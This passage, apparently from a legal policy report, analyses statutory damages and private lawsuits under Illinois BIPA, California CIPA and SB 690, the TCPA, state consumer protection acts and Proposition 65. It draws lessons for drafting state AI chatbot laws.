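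Standing can also depend on which duty the company broke. In *Bryant v. Compass Group* (2020), a worker had to use her fingerprint to buy food from a vending machine at her workplace. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Illinois, held that taking her fingerprint without informed consent injured her by depriving her of the chance to decide. It held that the company's failure to publish a deletion schedule did not injure her, because that duty was owed to the public at large. AI laws contain many similar duties, such as publishing a safety plan or a yearly count of crisis referrals.

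California's SB 243 and Oregon's SB 1546 both use "injury in fact," a phrase from federal standing law. A chatbot company can argue that the legislature meant the federal test, and that a user whose only complaint is a missing notice fails it. A drafter who wants a violation alone to be enough should say so in the bill and avoid the federal phrase. The consumer groups' model bill declares every violation an injury. State judges can apply such a declaration, but after *TransUnion* a federal judge would still look for real harm. A drafter who wants to require more than a violation can list the qualifying harms and their thresholds, as SB 1119 does.

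### A new violation at every scan

In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court decided two more cases that made BIPA claims far larger. The first, *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers*, gave plaintiffs five years to sue instead of one. In the second, *Cothron v. White Castle*, a restaurant manager had scanned her fingerprint to open her pay stubs and use the company's computers. White Castle argued that she had a claim only for the first scan, which would have made her suit too late. The court held that a new claim arises each time a company scans or transmits biometric data without consent.

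A worker who clocks in and out for a shift and a meal break makes four scans a day, or 1,000 in a year of 250 working days. The table shows what the worker could claim for them under each rule.

| Rule | Violations | If negligent | If reckless or intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year to sue, every scan counts | 1,000 | $1 million | $5 million |
| Five years to sue, every scan counts | 5,000 | $5 million | $25 million |
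| One recovery per person | 1 | $1,000 | $5,000 |

If the time clock also sent each scan to a payroll company, the figures in the first two rows could double, because *Cothron* treats a transmission as a separate violation.

These sums have little to do with harm. After the first scan the employer already has the fingerprint, so the 5,000th scan adds almost no risk. Counting every scan also rewards delay, since a worker who knew about the missing form could add $4,000 to the claim each workday. Justice Overstreet wrote in dissent that nothing in BIPA suggested the legislature wanted "crippling liability" for repeated scans of the same finger.

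The majority answered that the statute awards damages "for each violation" and that each scan without consent breaks the rule. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 current and former employees, or roughly $1.8 million each. The justices thought the legislature should deal with that problem and invited it to do so. They also observed that under BIPA a winner "may" recover damages, which gives judges discretion over the award, and that nothing in the statute authorizes an award that would destroy a business.

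That discretion protects a company only at the end of a case. Before then, neither side knows whether a judge would cut a $17 billion claim to $17 million or to $500 million, and a company that can't survive the higher figure will settle rather than risk it. Plaintiffs' lawyers frequently cited the threat of ruinous damages to raise their settlement demands, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*. Shook is a defense firm, so it sees these demands firsthand but also has reason to complain about them. A legislature that wants judges to reduce awards should list what they must consider, such as the harm, the company's size and how quickly it corrected the problem.

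### $228 million from one violation each

The first BIPA case decided by a jury shows that a large class can lead to very large damages even when violations are counted per person rather than per scan. Richard Rogers, a truck driver, had to register and scan his fingerprints to pass through automatic gates at BNSF Railway's rail yards. In October 2022 a federal jury found that BNSF had violated BIPA recklessly or intentionally 45,600 times, once for each driver whose fingerprints it had registered. At $5,000 per violation, the damages came to $228 million.

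After *Cothron* came out four months later, the drivers' lawyers asked the judge to recalculate the damages because each driver might have scanned a finger many times, as Harger recounts. BNSF could point to the decision's passage about discretion. The judge threw out the $228 million award so that a new trial could decide the amount, and BNSF settled for $75 million in 2024. That is about a third of the verdict and, before lawyers' fees, about $1,645 for each of the 45,600 violations.

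BNSF had lost on liability, a jury had chosen the higher of the two sums that BIPA sets for a single violation, and the state's highest court had said that every scan counted as a separate violation. The drivers still settled for an amount per person between those two sums.

### What cases usually settle for

Other BIPA settlements stayed close to the damages for one violation per person. Bloomberg Law's *Analyzing Biometric Data Privacy Class Action Settlements* (2024) presents a database that the consulting firm Edgeworth Economics built from more than 100 settlements reached after *Rosenbach*. The database separates workplace cases, usually over time clocks, from cases brought by customers and others outside the workplace.

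| | Workplace cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of settlements | 78% | 22% |
| Median class size | 777 people | 63,450 people |
| Median settlement per class member | $900 | $207 |

A workplace case with the median class size and the median payment per person would settle for about $700,000, and a non-workplace case with its own medians would settle for about $13 million. Payments per person are probably higher in workplace cases because the classes are smaller. At $1,000 each, 777 workers could claim $777,000, which many employers or their insurers can pay. At the same rate, 63,450 customers could claim $63 million, and a company that could not pay that much would offer less per person. When damages are a fixed sum per person with no overall limit, the settlement per person tends to fall as the number of victims grows.

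These figures rose only modestly after *Cothron*. The average workplace settlement increased 25 percent, from $838 per class member before February 2023 to $1,049 afterward. The share of workplace settlements above $1,000 per person rose from 34 to 46 percent. *Tims* came out the same month and the BNSF verdict a few months earlier, so *Cothron* may not account for all of the increase. Even after the increase, a worker with a theoretical $5 million claim settled for about what the statute offers for one negligent violation.

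Average settlement amounts can hide the cases in which the threat of per-scan damages mattered most. A company with a good defense, such as evidence that most workers had signed a release, should settle for much less than $1,000 per person. If fear of per-scan damages made it pay $900 per person, the settlement would be strategic but look ordinary in the data. Testing for this would require comparing settlements with the strength of each case, which the database does not do.

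Harger's study has become a common source for the claim that BIPA mainly enriches lawyers. Harger was senior economist at the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, and examined eight class settlements with consumers. Law firms received an average of $11.5 million per firm per case, almost 23,000 times the $506 that individuals received on average. That ratio compares one firm with one person out of thousands, so it doesn't show what share of the money went to lawyers. For example, if a single firm earned $11.5 million as 30 percent of a settlement, the total would be about $38 million, and the remaining $27 million could pay $506 each to some 53,000 people.

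The more important figure in the study is the lawyers' share of the settlement money, which was typically 20 to 40 percent. The caps on their fees averaged 30 percent. Whether that is too much depends on how much work the lawyers did and how much risk they took, which these figures don't measure.

Harger's $506 average has a different problem, because it covers only people who filed a claim, and each share is larger when fewer people file. This helps explain why it is more than twice Edgeworth's median of $207, which divides the money among the whole class. Neither figure shows how many people received nothing because they never filed.

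### One recovery per person

Legislators had seen the counting problem before *Cothron*. In the 2019–2020 session, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3591* would have limited damages for negligence to a single collection of each person's data. The bill failed in January 2021, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. In the next session, *SB0056* would have gone further by basing damages on actual loss, leaving most BIPA plaintiffs with nothing to collect. It did not become law either.

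After the *White Castle* decision, the legislature amended the law, effective 2 August 2024. A company that keeps scanning the same finger with the same kind of device now commits only one violation, and the worker can collect damages for it only once. Repeated disclosures to one recipient also count once. The amendment also lets companies obtain consent by electronic signature. It did not change the rule from *Rosenbach* that people can sue without proving harm.

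The text of the limit is narrower than the phrase "one recovery per person" suggests. Duffy, Ortiz and Moore (2026), in *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling*, warn that a different method of collection or another recipient could support a separate award. The limit also does not expressly cover other duties, such as publishing a deletion schedule or storing data safely. If a warehouse scans workers' fingerprints at the time clock and their faces at the door, and sends the fingerprints to both a payroll company and a security company, a worker might seek four awards, or $4,000 for negligence. That is far less than $5 million, and it bears some relation to what the company did, since each additional recipient is another place the data could leak from.

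The legislature did not specify whether the amendment applied to pending cases, which led to a great deal of litigation. Under Illinois law, a change in remedies applies to pending cases, while a change in substantive rights normally does not. Federal trial judges disagreed about which kind of change this was. One of them, Elaine Bucklo, ruled in November 2024 that the amendment applied to an older case, then reversed herself four months later.

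The Seventh Circuit settled the question for federal courts on 1 April 2026 in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad*, which combined three appeals. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged about 1,500 fingerprint scans, so at $5,000 each he could have sought $7.5 million for himself. John Gregg alleged at least 700 violations by his employer. Brandon Willis had brought a proposed class action with potential damages in the billions. Law360's *Reginald Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* reports that one judge said at the hearing that billions of dollars depended on how the court labeled the change.

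Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that the court treated the amendment as a change in remedies because the legislature had amended the section on damages and left the section on companies' duties alone. The judges also relied on the discretion over damages that *Cothron* had recognized. Since plaintiffs were never guaranteed a particular award, a lower maximum took away nothing they already owned. The judges reconciled their decision with *Cothron* by separating when a claim arises from how much a plaintiff can recover, two questions the earlier case had seemed to join. A new claim can still arise with every scan, which matters for the deadline to sue, but the plaintiff collects only once.

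Companies could lose the benefit of *Clay*, because the Seventh Circuit was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule, and state judges are free to disagree. Several state courts had already refused to apply the amendment to older cases, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* noted that no Illinois appellate court had decided the issue when *Clay* was decided.

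Smaller claims may also no longer qualify for federal court. An individual suit between citizens of different states needs more than $75,000 at stake, and most large class actions need more than $5 million. Clay's own claim fell from $7.5 million to perhaps $5,000. A class of 777 workers could seek at most $3.9 million for one reckless violation each, before attorney's fees. If a federal judge sends such a case back to state court, the state judge may still count every scan as a separate violation.

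The amendment still leaves a great deal of money at stake when classes are large. A class action over face scans in the iPhone's photo software could reportedly cost Apple up to $32.5 billion (Young, 2026, *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*). That equals $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people, so the figure does not depend on the number of scans. The Seventh Circuit declined to hear Apple's appeal against the decision to let the case proceed as a class action. In October 2026, a judge largely rejected Apple's attempt to avoid a trial (Holland, 2026, *Apple can’t escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans*).

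California's SB 243 and Oregon's SB 1546 contain the wording that caused the trouble in Illinois, a fixed sum for each violation with no limit on repeated violations against the same person. In the missing-notice example, suppose that each of the 20,000 California users opened the chatbot five times during the ten days. If a judge counted every conversation that began without a notice, the company's exposure would rise from $20 million to $100 million. A drafter could prevent this by adapting the Illinois amendment to treat all failures to give the same user the same notice as one violation, and by adding that the rule applies to pending cases. The company would still face $20 million in exposure for $1 million of assumed harm, so the bill would also need a lower sum per person or a limit on the total.

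### How many suits, and why they fell in 2025

The published counts of BIPA suits differ so much that two writers could describe different histories. They come from different courts and databases.

| Source | What it counts | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Harger | State and federal cases in the Westlaw database | 9 in 2018, 134 in 2019, 209 in 2020 |
| Fensom and colleagues | Federal cases in the Lex Machina database | 12 in 2018, 173 in 2020 |
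| Duane Morris | Class actions in state and federal courts in Illinois | More than 300 a year from 2019; 417 in 2023, 427 in 2024, 150 in 2025 |

Fensom and colleagues at the consulting firm Analysis Group, along with their reviewers, read the records of 909 cases filed between January 2015 and 1 September 2024. No database systematically covers cases that stayed in state court, so they left those out. Harger tried to include both federal and state cases but found fewer for 2018 than Fensom's team found in federal court alone, so Harger's search probably missed some. The law firm Duane Morris, which defends companies in class actions, reports the highest numbers, perhaps because it follows state filings more closely.

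The choice of courts also affects who appears to be suing. Workers were the plaintiffs in 58 percent of the federal cases, while about 88 percent of the cases in Harger's data, which covers all courts, concerned time clocks. Time-clock suits often involve an Illinois employer and Illinois workers, so the company cannot easily get the case into federal court, and a federal sample contains too few of them. Harger's 88 percent is probably too high, because the study also analyzes 121 separate consumer cases, which alone make up 18 percent of the 677 cases in the original search.

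Class actions fell 65 percent, from 427 in 2024 to 150 in 2025, according to counts in Legal Newsline (2026). The article gives the decline as "nearly 185%," which is the drop of 277 suits as a percentage of the 2025 count rather than the 2024 count. Settlements fell by 34 percent, from about $206 million to $136.6 million. One would expect this smaller decline when most suits that settle in a given year began in earlier years.

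Duane Morris credits the 2024 amendment for the drop in suits, and believes that plaintiffs' lawyers moved on to statutes that might pay better. The timing fits, but if employers were already settling for about $900 per worker, a law that still allows $1,000 per worker should not have made two thirds of the suits unprofitable. The amendment could explain the whole drop only if the threat of per-scan damages had kept settlements near $900. Data on settlements per worker since 2024 would show whether they fell once that threat was gone. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that legal experts expected *Clay* to lower settlement values, which suggests they thought the threat had been raising them.

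Other causes may have contributed to the drop in suits. Some claims have moved into mass arbitration, in which thousands of people bring nearly identical private claims against one company, and counts of court filings don't include those. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes BIPA as a staple of mass arbitration in 2025. It counted "at least 100" proposed class actions that year, which is consistent with the 150. Lawyers may also have run short of targets after suing thousands of companies in a decade, and some employers may have started to obtain consent, which electronic signatures made easier. The cause matters to a drafter because fewer suits are a success for BIPA if companies are complying, but if lawyers merely moved to a statute that pays better, workers may have lost the people who enforced the law for them.

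### Whether companies changed their behavior

These suits are all meant to make companies ask for consent before they collect biometric data, but the studies of BIPA count cases and dollars, not how often companies ask. The evidence on companies' behavior is mostly individual examples, and in the clearest ones the company withheld a feature instead of asking for consent. Google turned off the Nest camera feature that recognizes familiar faces for users in Illinois, as Harger notes, and had earlier kept its museum selfie feature out of the state.

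Withdrawal of the feature is hard to judge. A home camera also records delivery drivers and neighbors, and Google has no practical way to get a written release from everyone who comes to the door. Illinois residents lost a feature that some of them wanted, while their visitors avoided face scans they had never agreed to. Whether that counts as over-enforcement depends on the value of the visitors' privacy, which a fixed $1,000 per person does not measure.

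Facebook's BIPA settlement may have contributed to its decision to shut down face recognition later the same year. But the company dropped the system everywhere, not just in Illinois, and it also faced pressure from regulators and the public.

For ordinary employers, there is only indirect evidence. Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row* reports that in 2026 a federal judge let a class action proceed against Universal Intermodal Services, one of the employers in the *Clay* appeals, although some of the workers might have signed consent forms. Duffy and colleagues advise employers to collect releases before the first scan, keep proof of them, check that vendors delete old data, and consider offering an alternative to biometric clocks. Such detailed advice probably means that some clients want it, but it doesn't show how many employers follow it.

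Suits against suppliers could have a wider effect, because one supplier can add a consent screen to every time clock it sells. Kronos, a time clock maker, paid $15.3 million in 2022 to settle claims by its customers' employees. Some courts have allowed claims against suppliers that never dealt directly with the workers, while others have dismissed suits against companies that only provided the technology or stored the data. The same question of who is liable arises under an AI law when one company builds a model and another offers it to the public, so the bill should specify which company owes each duty.

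A researcher could measure BIPA's effect by surveying employers that use fingerprint clocks in Illinois and in neighboring states without such a law, and asking to see their consent forms. For a new AI law, the legislature could pay someone to check a sample of products before the law takes effect and again two years later. If the law requires a chatbot notice, the checker would open a few hundred chatbots and record whether the notice appears.

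## What consumer and wiretap laws show about technical violations

Illinois legislators had fingerprint scanners in mind when they wrote BIPA, but other statutes with fixed damages now apply to technology their drafters did not foresee. The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) dates from 1967, when the concern was telephone wiretapping. Section 637.2 lets an injured person sue for $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damages, whichever is greater. The person does not need to have suffered actual damages, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026).

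### From telephone taps to website trackers

A pen register is a device that records the numbers dialed from a telephone but not the words spoken. In 2015 California banned using one without a court order, mainly to guide police and judges on when to issue such orders. The law's definition covers any "device or process" that records "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information." Legislators put the ban in the same chapter as the 1967 wiretap rules, so the $5,000 clause applied to it automatically. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 690* (2026), they gave that result little if any thought.

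Plaintiffs' lawyers later applied the ban to websites. When someone opens a shop's home page, the browser sends the shop an IP address, the number used to deliver the page to the visitor. If the page contains an advertising company's code, the browser sends that company the address too. Plaintiffs argue that the shop has therefore installed a "process" that records "addressing" information, even if the visitor doesn't buy or type anything.

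Federal trial judges in California have mostly let these claims proceed. In *Shah v. Fandom* (2024), the judge reasoned that a visitor who reveals an IP address to a website has not necessarily agreed to reveal it to outside trackers. Most state trial judges have not let such claims proceed. In *Casillas v. Transitions Optical*, one wrote that the plaintiff was "merely describing what happens every time any user accesses any website." No California appellate court has published a decision on the question. The committee's analysis leans toward the federal reading, because courts were already applying the similar federal law to the internet before 2015. A business facing such a claim therefore could not count on early dismissal.

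The bill's sponsor counted about 600 suits when legislators took up the problem in February 2025 and nearly 4,000 by mid-2026. Both figures appear to be running totals, since defense lawyers told CalMatters (2026) that plaintiffs had filed more than 4,000 claims over four years. If so, plaintiffs filed about 190 suits a month after February 2025.

### Why a business pays a demand letter

Most of these disputes start with a letter that threatens a suit and offers to settle. Suppose a plumber receives one over a single visit to the plumber's website. The claim is worth $5,000 and has a 20 percent chance of succeeding, so the expected judgment is $1,000. A lawyer would charge $15,000 to get the case dismissed, and under the American rule the plumber pays that even after winning. Settling for anything below $16,000 is therefore better for the plumber than fighting. The sender can reuse an earlier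 letter with the name changed, which might cost $200. Rosenberg and Shavell described this kind of nuisance suit.

The sender can repeat this for every business in a city. The sponsor, a business group called the Alliance for Legal Fairness, describes a one-lawyer firm in Los Angeles that targeted about 40 plumbing and heating companies around Sacramento. The plaintiff in every case was another lawyer, who had never been a customer. If half of the companies paid $5,000 each, the letters would bring in $100,000 and cost $8,000 to send.

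The sponsor wanted the law changed, and nobody can check its estimate that "tens of thousands" of organizations received letters, because a business that pays before a suit leaves no public record. But the committee's staff also concluded that businesses were settling hastily and that this encouraged more letters. A legislature that counts only lawsuits will miss these settlements and underestimate how much a private right of action costs.

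Large companies settle too, but because they can't risk losing. The *Los Angeles Times* faced billions of dollars in potential damages in a pen-register suit and failed to get it dismissed. In 2026 it agreed to pay $3.85 million in a class settlement over website tracking, CalMatters reports. That equals the statutory damages for 770 violations, a tiny number compared with a big newspaper's readership. A two-way fee rule would help the plumber, who settles because a defense costs more than the claim. It would do little for the newspaper, which would need a limit on total damages.

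### SB 690 and its two readings

Governor Newsom signed SB 690 on 30 September 2026. From 1 January 2027, only the attorney general may sue a private business under section 637.2 for a pen-register violation on a website or app. The change also applies to pending claims in suits filed in 2025 or 2026. Businesses that have already settled will not get their money back, according to *California lawmakers pass SB 690, cutting CIPA tracking lawsuits* (Rijo, 2026). The conduct remains illegal, but the bill's sponsor says the attorney general has never enforced CIPA over online activity, so the ban may go unenforced for now.

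Supporters presented the bill as protection for small organizations. Gytahnna Loffgren, whose family runs a small solar installation company, told CalMatters that she felt "completely blindsided" by a suit for more than $35,000. Other defendants included a bakery and the Sacramento Food Bank. No legislator in either chamber voted against the bill.

Opponents believed large technology companies were behind these small ones. Meta, Amazon, Google and X backed the bill, and the Alliance for Legal Fairness spent more than $234,000 lobbying for it in two quarters of 2026. CalMatters found that the coalition had searched court records for small-business owners and recruited them to testify. One critic quoted in KPBS's *Waves of lawsuits and internet tracking* (2026) had wanted to separate Meta from the smaller businesses, and believed the idea failed because Meta, Google and Oracle were behind the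 effort.

The opponents' reading fits the original bill better than the law that passed. The first version exempted any "commercial business purpose" from all of CIPA's main bans, including those on wiretapping and secret recording. That would have threatened cases such as *Frasco v. Flo Health*, in which a San Francisco jury found that Meta had collected data on users' periods and sex lives from a health app without consent. A judge has signaled that damages could reach $8 billion, and Meta has appealed. The final version doesn't change those bans or the right to sue over them, and some opponents then dropped their opposition.

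But the law still protects Meta's trackers from private pen-register suits as fully as the bakery's. The legislature could have helped small organizations by exempting those below a certain number of visitors, or by letting first-time violators remove the tracker and pay nothing. Either would have kept private enforcement against the companies that collect the most data. More changes may follow, as the coalition plans to seek changes to the wiretap rules. In his signing message, quoted in WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026), Newsom called other parts of CIPA "susceptible to abuse by overly aggressive litigants."

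Plaintiffs' lawyers had started moving to other claims by the time Newsom signed SB 690. Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026), in *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, report demand letters based on CIPA's wiretap ban, the federal Wiretap Act, a computer-access law and fraud. Some of the fraud claims concern sites with cookie banners that let visitors refuse tracking but don't stop it when they do. Some businesses had installed those banners in response to CIPA claims. A broken banner is a more serious wrong than a missing one because it tells visitors something false, so this part of the shift may improve enforcement.

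### Wiretap claims against AI tools

The claims that survive SB 690 matter more for AI. Section 631 of CIPA prohibits reading the contents of a communication in transit without consent, and section 632 prohibits recording a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it. Damages are still $5,000 per violation. If the chatbot company in the missing-notice example had let an outside vendor read the conversations of its 20,000 California users without consent, damages for one violation per user would total $100 million, five times the exposure under SB 243 for leaving out the notice.

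A company can't eavesdrop on a conversation it is part of, so plaintiffs suing under section 631 usually argue that an outside AI vendor was listening in. Judges have used two tests to decide whether the vendor counts as an outsider. Under the extension test, a vendor is an outsider if it uses the calls for its own purposes. If it only processes them for the business, it is treated like the business's own tape recorder. Under the capability test, a vendor is an outsider if it is merely able to use the calls for its own purposes.

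The capability test has won several early rulings:

| Case | AI tool | Why the claim went forward |
|---|---|---|
| *Ambriz v. Google*, February 2025 | Call-center assistant | Google was capable of using the calls to train its models |
| *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, August 2025 | Voice agent taking Domino's orders | The vendor was capable of using the calls for itself |
| *Valencia v. Invoca*, November 2025 | Software analyzing customer calls | The vendor was capable of using the calls and allegedly did |
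| *In re Otter.AI*, August 2026 | Meeting notetaker | The vendor allegedly kept conversations and used them to develop its models |

In *Ambriz*, Google argued that it had not trained its AI on any of the data, but the judge rejected that defense at that stage of the case (Goodwin, 2025). The caller in *Taylor* thought she was giving her address and credit card details to a Domino's employee (Wilson Sonsini, 2025). Judge Susan Illston applied the capability test in that case (Duane Morris, *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*, 2025). The judge in *Valencia* acknowledged that courts were divided (Farley and Saladrigas, *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, 2026). The *Otter.AI* judge relied on alleged actual use (Baird Holm, *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal*, 2026).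 She let federal wiretap and BIPA claims proceed but dismissed the computer-hacking claims (MLex, *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed*, 2026).

None of these four rulings found a company liable. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Companies have done better once courts considered evidence. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (2025), a shopper sued over a chat window that a vendor ran on the shoe company's website. The federal appeals court for California found no proof that the vendor had read or tried to read her messages, and the law firm Fisher Phillips stresses that the ability to read them was not enough. In October 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for an eating-disorder clinic whose website used Meta's tracker, because undisputed evidence showed that Meta had not read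 the messages in transit. He called CIPA's language "a total mess" and urged the legislature to start again.

If plaintiffs tend to survive a motion to dismiss and companies tend to win only after gathering evidence, a company has to pay for most of a lawsuit before it can clear itself. A weak claim can then settle for nearly as much as the company would spend defending against it. A law's drafters could shorten these lawsuits by making liability depend on actual use of the conversation and by requiring the vendor to disclose early what it did with the data.

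Federal courts have also blocked some AI claims for other reasons. In July 2026, a judge dismissed *Thele v. Google*, a case over Gemini features in Gmail and other services, because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) suggests that another plaintiff, who sued SoundHound over an AI agent that answered her call to Chipotle, left out federal claims to stay in state court, where the rules on standing can be looser. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (Aiello) contrasts *Ambriz* with the later appeals ruling in *Popa v. Microsoft*, which held that routine website tracking had not harmed the plaintiff. The two rulings can coexist because a recorded phone call reveals much more than a record of clicks.

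The federal Wiretap Act normally allows an interception if one party consents, and it exempts communication providers acting in the ordinary course of business. In January 2026 a federal judge in Illinois used that exemption to dismiss a suit over AI transcription of calls to dental clinics, finding that listening and transcribing were essential to the provider's service. The same calls might have supported a claim in California, where everyone on the line must consent.

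CIPA also covers conduct that few people would call technical. Patients in two California suits allege that doctors' offices recorded their appointments with AI tools, and that the software then wrote in their medical notes that they had agreed. Users of Granola, a meeting notetaker, can record colleagues without a visible sign that it is running, and the complaint against the company alleges that it markets this as a feature. The statute sets the same $5,000 in damages for secretly recording a medical appointment as for collecting an IP address. Drafters of AI laws should therefore check which duties a damages clause will cover, including any that a later legislature may add to the same chapter.

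### $500 a call

The federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 has reached AI in a similar way. It bans most calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice is "artificial." In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that federal trial judges do not have to follow the commission's reading of the act, although they may well agree with it about AI-generated voices.

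A person who receives an illegal call can recover actual losses or $500 per call, whichever is greater, and a judge may triple the award if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly. An AI agent that made 10,000 calls without consent could cost its operator $5 million, or $15 million if tripled. These per-call amounts are a tenth to less than a third of CIPA's, but callers make many calls. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus*, a jury found that a marketing company had made about 1.85 million illegal calls, which came to $925 million at $500 each. In 2022, a federal appeals court told the trial judge to consider whether so large a total violated the Constitution.

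Counting violations is simpler for unwanted calls than under BIPA or CIPA, because each call interrupts someone again and later calls are as annoying as the first. Statutory damages per event make sense for an AI law only where each event does new harm.

### Heavy litigation without a fee clause

Neither the telephone act nor CIPA's section 637.2 provides for attorney's fees. Plaintiffs under both can still ask for a share of a class fund, and a general California statute lets judges award fees for suits that benefit the public. But thousands of suits have been filed under these laws without a fee clause, so leaving one out of an AI bill would not prevent similar litigation if the bill offered $5,000 per violation without proof of harm.

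The telephone act's sponsor, Senator Ernest Hollings, had hoped that people would take their $500 claims to small claims court without a lawyer. Instead, lawyers found they could combine thousands of claims or file many similar ones. The telephone suits that Goldberg and Hansen counted reflect this practice more than the individual claims Hollings had in mind.

The absence of a fee clause affects which cases lawyers take. Suppose a patient has good evidence that a clinic secretly recorded one appointment, but proving it would take 60 hours of a lawyer's time. A one-third share of a $5,000 award would pay the lawyer $1,667, or about $28 an hour. The lawyer could earn more by sending form letters about website trackers. A fixed sum without a fee clause can therefore produce many weak, inexpensive claims while leaving a strong individual claim without a lawyer. A lower sum for each violation,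 combined with fees for plaintiffs who prove real harm, would give lawyers more reason to take the patient's case and less reason to send form letters.

Class actions avoid this problem only where members' claims are similar enough. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, four federal courts recently refused to let website-tracking cases proceed as class actions, partly because judges would have had to examine what each visitor had disclosed and agreed to. When a class does win money, each person may get little. The SB 690 sponsor cites 64 health care class actions under CIPA in which lawyers' fees averaged over $2 million per case and each class member recovered $17.67 on average. Like Harger's, this comparison sets the fee for a whole case against one person's share. If the fee was a third of the money, the remaining $4 million would be enough to pay $17.67 each to about 226,000 people.

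### State consumer protection acts

Every state also has a general law against deceptive business practices, and most of these laws cover unfair practices as well. They are known as UDAP statutes, for unfair and deceptive acts and practices. They are modeled on the Federal Trade Commission Act, which only the government can enforce, but the states added private rights of action. Their wording is general enough that a consumer can use them against a company that lies about what its AI does, even if the state has no AI law. A legislature can also make breach of an AI law a violation of the general act, as Washington and Tennessee have done. The consequences vary greatly by state.

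| Law | What a consumer must show | What a consumer can recover | Lawyers' fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey Consumer Fraud Act | A measurable loss of money or property | Three times the loss | Court must award them to a winning consumer |
| Massachusetts Chapter 93A | Injury | Actual damages or $25, whichever is greater; two to three times actual damages for a willful or knowing violation | Court must award them to a winning consumer, with an exception for rejected offers |
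| New York General Business Law § 349 | Injury | Actual damages or $50, whichever is greater; up to triple damages, capped at $1,000, if willful | Court may award them to a winning consumer |
| Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act | A loss | Actual damages | Court may award them to whichever side wins |
| California Unfair Competition Law | Lost money or property | Refund and injunction, but no damages | No clause in the act |
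| Mississippi Consumer Protection Act | A measurable loss of money or property | Actual damages; no class actions | Winning business may recover them if the suit was frivolous |

The consumer laws of New Jersey, Florida and Mississippi could all be described as providing a private right of action, but they differ in how practical it is to sue. In New Jersey, a user who paid $20 for a chatbot subscription because of a false claim could seek $60 and have the company pay the lawyer. In Florida, the user could recover $20 but might owe the company's legal fees if the suit failed. In Mississippi, the user would have to pay a lawyer to recover $20 and could not join a class action, so hardly anyone would sue.

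The loss requirement prevents most lawsuits over technical violations. A person who used the chatbot for free could not sue in New Jersey over a missing notice alone. Multiplying a real loss also keeps the award in some proportion to the harm, unlike a fixed $5,000 award. But, as in Washington, the loss requirement excludes a teenager whose only harm is emotional. A drafter who links an AI law to the state's general act needs to read that act's injury clause first and add any nonfinancial harms that the AI law is meant to prevent.

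In Massachusetts, a consumer must usually send a demand letter describing the practice and the injury 30 days before suing. If the consumer rejects a reasonable written offer made within those 30 days, a court can limit the recovery to that offer and must deny fees for later work. A business that deleted someone's recording and offered fair compensation could therefore stop its costs from growing. CIPA gives a business no such protection, so the person who sent the demand can refuse a fair offer and continue with the claim. The Massachusetts rule works because the court compares the offer with the injury actually suffered, so it would be less effective under a statute that fixed the value of every claim at $5,000.

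### Too many suits and too few remedies

The best-known empirical study of these acts, *State Consumer Protection Acts* (2009), found signs of over-enforcement. It was produced by the Searle Civil Justice Institute, then at Northwestern University. Reported decisions under the acts in federal trial courts and state appellate courts rose 119 percent between 2000 and 2007. People with experience of the Federal Trade Commission reviewed a sample of the claims for the institute and judged that only about 22 percent involved conduct that was illegal under the commission's standards.

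Both findings rest on reported decisions, which are a small and unusual part of all disputes because most cases settle or end without a written opinion. The reviewers also applied a federal standard, although many states deliberately protect consumers more broadly than the commission does, so a claim that failed their test could still have been sound under the law it was based on. The study supports concern about combining vague duties with generous remedies, but it can't show how many suits were worthless.

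Meanwhile, many people with real problems get little or no legal help. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans received no help or not enough for 92 percent of the civil legal problems that substantially affected them. The survey covered matters such as housing and health care as well as consumer disputes, and a lawyer could not have won every case. Still, it shows that someone who lost a few hundred dollars to a misleading AI service is unlikely to find a lawyer.

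These findings are compatible because lawyers choose cases by how much they pay rather than by how badly someone was hurt. A high fixed sum attracts lawyers to violations they can find from a desk, such as a tracker on a website. A person with a modest, disputed loss needs a lawyer to interview witnesses and obtain records, and a fixed sum alone may not cover that work. If legislators respond to lawsuits over technical violations by removing the private right to sue, that person will have even more trouble getting help.

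### Where Proposition 65 money goes

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, is the closest older model for an AI notice law. It requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to listed chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. A private person can sue in the public interest after giving the business and public prosecutors 60 days' notice, if no prosecutor is already pursuing the case. The plaintiff doesn't have to show injury. Penalties can reach $2,500 per violation per day, but the plaintiff keeps only 25 percent and the state takes the rest. The plaintiff can also recover attorney's fees.

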